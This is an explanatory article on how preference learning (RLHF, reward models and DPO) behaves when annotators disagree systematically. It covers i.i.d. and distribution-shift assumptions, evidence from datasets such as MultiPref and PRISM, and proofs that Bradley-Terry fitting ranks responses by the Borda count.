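# How preference learning holds up when annotators disagree systematically

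## What does preference learning assume about its labels?

Preference learning trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices between pairs of answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers people picked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use choices partly because they are easy to give. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or politeness.

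The people who make the choices are annotators, and those a company hires for one dataset form that dataset's annotator pool. Annotators often disagree. Some of this disagreement is label noise, meaning errors that make a recorded label differ from the annotator's actual judgment or from an assumed true answer, such as a misclick or a hurried guess at the end of a shift. Some is systematic disagreement, which depends on the annotator or the item and would therefore recur if the company collected the labels again. For example, one annotator may want a plain recommendation in reply to a medical question while another wants the risks first, and neither is mistaken. The usual training methods do not separate systematic disagreement from noise. The harm this does depends on which of the methods' assumptions the systematic disagreement breaks.

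### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process for InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models trained this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and showed them prompts that came mostly from its own customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise choices, so four responses yield six choices and nine yield 36.

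Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on chatbots. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. Standard training uses the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, but not the person's identity.

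The next step fits a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Scores are not observable, so something has to connect them to choices, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so labels can determine only the differences between scores. In practice, the developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible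 by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

RLHF then adjusts the language model itself to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

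Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

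The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it drops out of the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the two language models remain. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right),$$

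where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $i$ counts through them. At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero and each comparison contributes a loss of about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a preferred response while halving that of its rival, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. DPO drops the reward model as a separate object but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so whatever disagreement does to a fitted score it also does to DPO.

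### Three assumptions in one loss

Both losses contain one term per comparison, and each term contains a Bradley-Terry probability. Interpreting the result as what people will want from the deployed model requires three assumptions, which are easy to conflate.

Independence means that knowing one label does not help to predict another. Identical distribution means that every example (prompt, pair of responses and label together) comes from the same distribution. Together, these conditions are called i.i.d., and they concern only the training examples. Developers also need the training distribution to match the deployment distribution, meaning the prompts, responses and people's judgements that the system meets in use. Jian and Yang (2026) observe in *TPO* that standard DPO assumes this match. The single-score assumption is the Bradley-Terry model itself, in which one score per response explains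 how often people choose it.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spells out the usual assumptions that the prompt and the two responses come from one distribution and that the label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. It adds that the field has mostly relied on these assumptions without noticing.

A more basic assumption is that a label records a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators sometimes answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably do record stable preferences, so their doubt applies mainly to value-laden questions, where we would also expect annotators to disagree.

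### A fresh annotator for every label

It is tempting to think that disagreement by itself ruins the i.i.d. assumption. It does not. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models a dataset in which each comparison goes to an annotator picked uniformly at random, who gives one noisy choice. Every label then comes out of the same procedure, and no label affects the next. The annotators may differ as much as they like. Their differences simply go into one pooled probability,

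$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_g \alpha_g\, p_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the share of annotators in group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's own probability of preferring $y_1$. If 70% of people always choose the first response and 30% never do, the pooled probability is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if every single person wavers and picks the first response seven times in ten. The Bradley-Terry fit is a score difference of 0.85 in both cases, although one population is split and the other merely undecided.

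For two responses that nobody compares with anything else, this causes no visible misfit, since some score difference matches any pooled probability strictly between zero and one. The trouble starts with a third response. Take three groups of equal size with the following orders of preference:

- the first group ranks A over B over C
- the second ranks B over C over A
- the third ranks C over A over B

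If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, even though each annotator's preferences are consistent and the labels are i.i.d. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both circular preferences and differences between annotators as violations of the Bradley-Terry assumption. A milder and more general problem is that an average of several logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve, so one set of scores tends to miss the pooled probabilities even when they give a consistent ranking.

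*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the label but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity. Fitting a model without this information still produces scores, and under the conditions of the paper's proof, those scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the same fit as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices at once.

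### The same annotator many times

Real projects do not recruit a new person for each comparison. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model. They draw each user independently from the population, let each one give several comparisons, and assume nothing about how one user's choices are related. Their model therefore treats users, but not labels, as i.i.d.

A made-up case shows how strongly labels from the same annotator can depend on each other. Half the population picks the shorter of two responses 90% of the time, and the other half picks it 10% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator picks the shorter response with probability 50%. But if she picks it in her first comparison, she picks it in the next with probability 82%, because she probably belongs to the half that likes short answers.

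Dependence of this sort makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. The standard measure is the design effect, $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is now the number of labels in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels from the same cluster. Dividing the total number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would estimate an average equally precisely. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.64. Forty annotators with 250 labels each produce 10,000 labels, but these are only as informative as about 62 independent labels for estimating how much the population likes short answers. On a question where annotators barely differ, $\rho$ is close to zero and little information is lost.

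Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to annotators who share an employer and working conditions. With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, they calculate an effective sample of about 48. The correlation is illustrative, and they say that nobody has measured it directly among RLHF annotators.

Labels can also depend on one another because they share a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that the choices from one ranking were so correlated that a reward model overfitted after a single pass through the shuffled data. They fixed this by processing all choices from a prompt together and averaging them. This addresses dependence within a ranking, but not between two rankings by the same person.

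The members of a small pool can also be treated as fixed. If a company assigns each comparison at random to one of the same forty people, the labels are i.i.d. draws from the mixture of those forty, but they can no longer be assumed to be i.i.d. draws from the population, whose mixture may differ. Ouyang and colleagues partly tested whether reward models generalize beyond the annotators they were trained on. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training annotators to 69.6% on the new ones. This suggests that reward models generalize well to new members of the same screened pool, but it is little evidence about people whom the recruiting would not have reached or the screening would have rejected.

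Some statistical guarantees require only that the examples be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than i.i.d. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. In the example, two labels from one randomly chosen annotator are exchangeable, since "shorter, then longer" and "longer, then shorter" each have probability 9%, but they are not independent. Labels from forty annotators, put in random order, are also exchangeable with one another. A label from a forty-first annotator is not exchangeable with them, because any two of the original labels may come from the same person, but the new label cannot share an annotator with any of them.

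### When the people, prompts or responses change

Dependence mostly costs precision. A change in the distribution can leave the estimate wrong however many labels there are. To see what can change, it helps to take the distribution apart, as Jian and Yang do:

$$P(x, v, s) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \alpha_g \; P_g(x)\; P_g(v \mid x)\; P_g(s \mid x, v).$$

The data come from $m$ groups of people, and $\alpha_g$ is the share from group $g$. Within a group, $P_g(x)$ is the distribution of prompts, $P_g(v \mid x)$ is the distribution of response pairs $v = (y_1, y_2)$ for a given prompt, and $P_g(s \mid x, v)$ is the distribution of the label $s$, which records which response wins. Each factor can change between training and deployment while the others stay fixed.

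| Name | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group shift | the shares $\alpha_g$ | Students label the data, and most users turn out to be pensioners. |
| Prompt shift | $P_g(x)$ | Students ask about homework in May and about summer jobs in July. |
| Response shift | $P_g(v \mid x)$ | Annotators compared answers of two paragraphs; after more training the model writes two pages. |
| Preference shift | $P_g(s \mid x, v)$ | Nurses who preferred the answer with the old dosage change their minds when a new guideline comes out. |

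Jian and Yang leave out response shift, reasoning that an existing preference dataset has a fixed list of response pairs. That is true of the training data, but in deployment the trained model writes the responses, and training is meant to change them. InstructGPT's developers could collect new comparisons on their latest model and repeat the cycle, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The KL penalty is also a partial safeguard because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, it stops the model from moving too far from the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

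Annotators' preferences can shift even when the world does not change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour different answers, though there is still little direct evidence from preference ranking. In their illustration, a fifth of the labels come from annotators under such strain, which raises the probability of one choice by 15 percentage points. The pooled probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score difference moves by 0.12. Correlation between annotators makes this shift harder to measure but does not reduce it.

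The most common measure of the size of a shift is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If group 1 supplies 70% of the training labels and group 2 supplies 30%, while in deployment the shares are 40% and 60%, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$.

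Suppose also that both groups see the same prompts and responses, and that group 1 prefers response A in 80% of cases and group 2 in 30%. The pooled preference for A is then 65% in training and 50% in deployment. This 15-point fall is the distance, 0.3, times the 50-point gap between the groups. If the groups had agreed, the change in shares would not have affected the labels. Nobody has changed their mind, but a developer who does not record group membership could not tell this fall from a shift in preferences. Exchangeability also fails, because swapping a training example for a deployment example now changes the joint distribution.

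For groups, calculating total variation requires only two lists of proportions. Prompts are harder because two large collections may share almost no identical prompts, so total variation computed on the raw texts would be close to its maximum of one even if the topics were much the same. Jian and Yang therefore measure prompt shift by distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts, so that a reworded question counts as a small change.

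## How much do annotators disagree, and is the disagreement random?

A change of annotators matters only if the old and new annotators judge the same responses differently. Testing this directly requires labels from both groups on the same comparisons, which few datasets have. MultiPref has them for 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) and two screened experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026), an independent researcher, uses these labels to examine what would change if only one of the two groups had labelled the benchmark.

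### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

The two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Two different labels have no majority, so combining them requires a rule, and the choice of rule greatly changes how often experts and crowdworkers appear to disagree. If every split counts as a tie, the two groups pick opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons. If a split goes to response A whenever either annotator chose it, and otherwise to B, the same labels give a figure of 29.8%.

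Jha's main analysis avoids the problem by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agree with each other and so do the crowdworkers. On these, the two pools give different labels in 23.6% of cases, including those where one pool calls a tie, and pick opposite winners in 9.2%. Results are similar for MT-Bench, a set of test questions with human votes, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts give different labels in 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and pick opposite winners in 8.5%.

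Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, since unanimous comparisons are probably the easier ones. But the same 265 or so comparisons make up both 9.2% of the unanimous subset and 2.5% of the whole dataset. Nobody knows how the split pools would have voted with more members. Ties make other agreement figures harder to interpret too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but named opposite winners only 10% of the time.

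It is also less clear than it seems that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose the pools did not differ at all, and every annotator independently picked the better response 80% of the time. Both pairs would be unanimous on 46% of comparisons, and among those the share with opposite winners would be

$$\frac{2\,(0.8)^2(0.2)^2}{\big(0.8^2+0.2^2\big)^2} \approx 0.11.$$

Random error of ordinary size could therefore produce a reversal rate of 9.2%. One check would be to regroup the four annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and see whether these pairs reverse each other less often, but Jha does not report doing this.

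The paper's test of LLM judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people, gives better evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. If the two groups were interchangeable, a judge should agree equally often with both. Jha tested two judges from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. On comparisons where the judge's verdict did not depend on which response came first, all three agreed less often with the expert majority than with the crowd majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over all comparisons the gaps are smaller, from 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touch zero. Jha first attributed the gap to label noise, but withdrew that explanation because the most self-consistent judge showed the smallest gap.

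A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans depends partly on which humans labeled the benchmark, and even more on the set-up. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons, and changing only the output format made one judge give contradictory verdicts on more than half of 500 items.

### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

On both MultiPref and MT-Bench, the two pools still ranked the six models in the same order. A model's rank depends on its win rate, which in MultiPref is averaged over about 3,500 comparisons, so labels that flip in its favour largely cancel those that flip against it. Switching pools moved the win rates by at most 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

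Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart, which gives each neighbouring pair about a 20% chance of swapping. With nine pairs, the chance that at least one swaps is $1 - 0.80^9$, or about 0.86 if the 20% is left unrounded. With twenty models, at least one swap is almost certain.

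These numbers are rough because they assume even spacing and independent, normally distributed shifts. In their support, Jha notes that the formula gives 28% for six models and that resampling the real data also gives 28%. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the real gaps are very uneven, ranging from 0.8 to 11.1 points. Jha estimates that the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, and applying the formula to all the real gaps gives about 60%. Still, the main argument doesn't need precise figures. The more models a leaderboard fits into the same range, the closer together they are and the more easily a new pool reorders them.

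Even a perfectly stable ranking would not show that the individual labels are safe to train on. Suppose two models answer 100 prompts, and each pool prefers the first model's answer on 60 of them. Both pools produce a 60% win rate, but they could disagree about the winner on as many as 80 prompts. A reward model trains on the individual labels, not the win rate. Training on many similar prompts will average out most of the reversals if they are random, but if they follow a pattern, for instance because experts prefer more cautious answers to medical questions, the reward model will learn the pattern of whichever pool supplied the labels. Jha tested only LLM judges and presents the extension to reward models as a conjecture.

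### What annotators disagree about

Whether the reversals follow a pattern depends on why people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for reasons in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

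The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Length was the most common cause, assigned to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the answers to a question about gold and silver necklaces ran to 356 and 53 words. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, respectively, and taste in creative writing in 14% and 22%. Underspecified prompts were a cause in 20% and 22%. For example, when told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server while the other printed a command line and waited. Annotators disagreed over two ways of refusing a request in 20% of the MultiPref sample but none of the HelpSteer2 sample, so the mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. Errors in the responses, factual or otherwise, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

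Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that reasonable grounds for disagreement usually exist. They inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so when two responses differ in length, for example, annotators may have disagreed for some other reason. And even if there is a plausible reason for a choice, the same annotator might not make that choice again.

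Disagreement over values is harder to find in ordinary datasets, partly because annotators may be choosing among responses that all express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses, including two written or selected to express opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model asked for four responses produced none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

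A forced choice can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and a majority accepted more than one response on 79% of them. The researchers interpret this as a sign of several valid points of view within one country. Their example is the date of independence, which can be 1957 for the Federation of Malaya or 1963 for Malaysia with Sabah and Sarawak. The 79% is weak support for this interpretation, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted response. The participants' written reasons are better evidence.

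Demographic groups explain some disagreement, though how much depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. A toxicity dataset and a chatbot-safety dataset had similarly low agreement, 0.27 and 0.24, but annotators' demographics, especially age, were strong predictors of the toxicity ratings and weak predictors of the safety ratings. An agreement score is therefore weak evidence of whether disagreement follows group lines. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged what someone should do in each of a set of everyday scenarios. Average choices were similar across all recorded groups, although most participants lived in the United States or the United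 Kingdom. Individuals can still differ widely when group averages are similar, and Xu and Jurgens (2026), in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, warn against predicting a person's labels from their group.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to separate random from systematic disagreement is to repeat the question. For a single comparison, let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator $i$ picks response A, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all annotators. Two different annotators give different answers with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One annotator, asked twice and with no memory of her first answer, contradicts herself with probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. Subtracting gives

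$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

which is zero if all annotators have the same probability and grows as they differ. In both the split and the undecided population from the earlier 70% example, two people disagree 42% of the time. But nobody in the split population ever contradicts herself, while everyone in the undecided one does so 42% of the time, so a second round of labels tells the two apart.

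Annotators often contradict themselves in the few studies that ask them to repeat a judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one answer used stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, which the researchers left out of their later tests. The sample is very small, and some of the other 32% may have changed only to a tie. Xu and Jurgens cite a larger body of evidence from Abercrombie and colleagues, who found annotators inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

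Subtracting one of these rates from the 50.1% disagreement between MultiPref's experts would not isolate the systematic part, because the people, tasks and rating scales all differ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was low to moderate, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, but no annotator's repeat rating moved by more than one point. The annotators therefore seem to have stable individual standards, although the measures used for agreement and for repeat ratings are not equally strict, and the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference.

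### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some self-contradiction may come from people who had no preference in the first place. PRISM, which covers 1,500 participants, contains cases where a person scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One participant gave a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Among 44 such cases with scores at least 15 points apart, the researchers classified 25 as answers without an underlying attitude and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these shares don't show how common the problem is in PRISM as a whole.

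In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the same person's ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging inconsistent annotators' ratings therefore does not necessarily give the rating that consistent annotators would give. However, part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

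*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty participants compared AI-written texts, and on four trials each, the experimenters presented the rejected text as the one the participant had chosen. Thirty-nine participants noticed none of the swaps. Inattention or politeness may explain this as much as a missing preference does, and some participants who did not object still gave reasons that fit their original choice.

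Consistent answers don't show that annotators interpret the instructions the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative while another reads it as emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers if asked again, and their disagreement would be systematic, but a clearer instruction would fix it.

Strain may shift even an annotator's real preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a rater state confound if it affects the label. They suggest it could arise in preference ranking because workers arrive strained from moderating violent material, or because the prompts they rank are themselves distressing. If such states vary independently and push choices in both directions, they behave like random noise. But when a whole team works under the same conditions, everyone's choices may shift the same way, and checks on agreement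 would miss the shift because the annotators would still agree with one another.

The available evidence comes from labelling tasks other than preference comparison. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. Over time, their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and long runs became most common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Fatigue would explain this, but so would later batches containing more texts of one kind. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers on language technology, rules out that alternative by showing sentences in random order. Among sentences from 2026 papers, one of its two annotators marked 5.6% as annoying in one batch and 10.0%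 in a batch labelled on another day, with no drift within either batch. The same annotator gave 67 of 80 hidden repeats the same label as before, so an annotator can label individual sentences fairly consistently even when their overall rate shifts.

### What a dataset has to record

Each kind of disagreement can be detected only if the dataset records the necessary information. Judgements from several annotators per comparison show which items divide people. A persistent identifier for each annotator shows whether the same people consistently take the same side. Repeating comparisons in a later session, with the responses in reverse order, measures how often people contradict themselves, and timestamps help to show whether their judgements drift. Background information about annotators allows tests for group differences, though people in the same group may still disagree.

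Well-known datasets lack much of this. In the table, HH is Anthropic's early dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Community Alignment is the dataset Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators per item | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 1 | No second opinions and no annotator identities |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | Identifies annotators, but each conversation has only one |
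| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | Original release had only average scores |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | Only two people from each pool |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | Less overlap on the remaining prompts |

Jha tried to repeat the comparison of pools on PRISM and HelpSteer2 but could not, because no two people rate the same conversation in PRISM and the HelpSteer2 data came without annotator identities. HelpSteer2's developers had also removed the samples with high disagreement from the original release. Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the full set and published the individual annotations, which restored the spread of opinion on each item. Planned repeats, in which the same person judges the same output twice, are even rarer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets seldom include them, so the team had to rely on accidental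 repeats and similar prompts.

Outsiders usually cannot find out who the annotators were for commercial models. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models have almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training since 2022.

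## What does one model learn from people who disagree?

When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, training pools everyone's choices and fits one score per response. This produces a single ranking even when people disagree systematically, so some rule must determine how much each preference counts. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry model rarely choose this rule deliberately. It follows from the loss function, and under ideal conditions it is a voting rule called the Borda count.

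### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating another response. For $m$ responses to one prompt,

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b),$$

where $p(a \succ b)$ is again the pooled probability of preferring $a$ to $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. They assume unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a fully flexible score, meaning that each response can take any score whatever the others have. They also add a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. The theorem does not require annotators to agree, or the Bradley-Terry model to be true of any of them.

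Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Leaving out the penalty, the loss for one prompt is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. Since $p(a \succ b) + p(b \succ a) = 1$, this condition simplifies to

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

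The right side is $m-1$ times the Borda count. A fitted model therefore predicts the correct total number of wins for each response, although it may be wrong about every individual pair. The ranking follows from adding ½ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ and the sum now includes every response. Since $f$ is increasing and is the same for every response, a higher Borda count means a higher score.

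Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, although the early versions assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO, where the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ replaces the score. DPO thus raises the probability of the Borda winner by the largest factor, but another response may remain more probable if it was much more probable under the reference model.

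### Three responses and two groups

Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, the other 40% rank B over C over A, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.6 + 0.6}{2} = 0.60, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.4 + 1}{2} = 0.70, \qquad \text{C: } \frac{0.4 + 0}{2} = 0.20.$$

The model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. Solving the equations above with A's score set to zero gives B a score of 0.305 and C a score of −1.24.

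| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But the totals are right. For example, A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns.

The same Borda counts result if each person gives one point to their first choice, half a point to their second and none to their third. A gets 0.6 points per person, all from the larger group. B gets 0.3 from that group and 0.4 from the other, for a total of 0.7. B wins because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last.

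Reinforcement learning then magnifies B's advantage. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal trained model produces B about $e^{0.305/0.1} \approx 21$ times as often as A. A, which 60% of the population prefers, would make up only about 5% of the model's answers.

### Changing the annotators or the comparisons

If the larger group grows from 60% to 70% and nothing else changes, A's Borda count rises to 0.70 and B's falls to 0.65, so A comes first. If the larger group's share is $\alpha$, A's count is $\alpha$ and B's is $1 - \alpha/2$, so they are equal at $\alpha = 2/3$. Two companies could recruit from the same population, happen to get 64% and 69% from this group, and train models that rank different answers first.

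Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, derive a general threshold above which one group's order decides the entire ranking. A share greater than

$$\frac{m-1}{m+N}$$

is enough, where $N$ is the smallest number of responses that the group places between any two responses on which people disagree. In the example, the first group puts nothing between A and B, so $N = 0$ and the threshold is again two thirds. With ten responses and $N = 0$, it is nine tenths. A smaller group can still get its favourite, however. In the example, the second group gets B whenever its share is above one third, thanks to the half points from the first group.

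Lin and Brown also prove that if every user finds unsafe behaviour so bad that it outweighs any difference in goals, a model trained on unlimited data scores all safe behaviour above all unsafe behaviour. They tested both results on simulated robots, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward favoured safe movements, as everyone wanted, but it overvalued the speeds and directions that the largest group preferred.

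If the split is again 60–40 but nobody compares B with C, the only evidence is that A beats each of them 60% of the time. The model then puts A first and scores B and C equally, although everyone prefers B to C. Solving the fitted equations for other frequencies shows that A still comes first whenever the comparison of B with C is less than a third as common as each of the other two.

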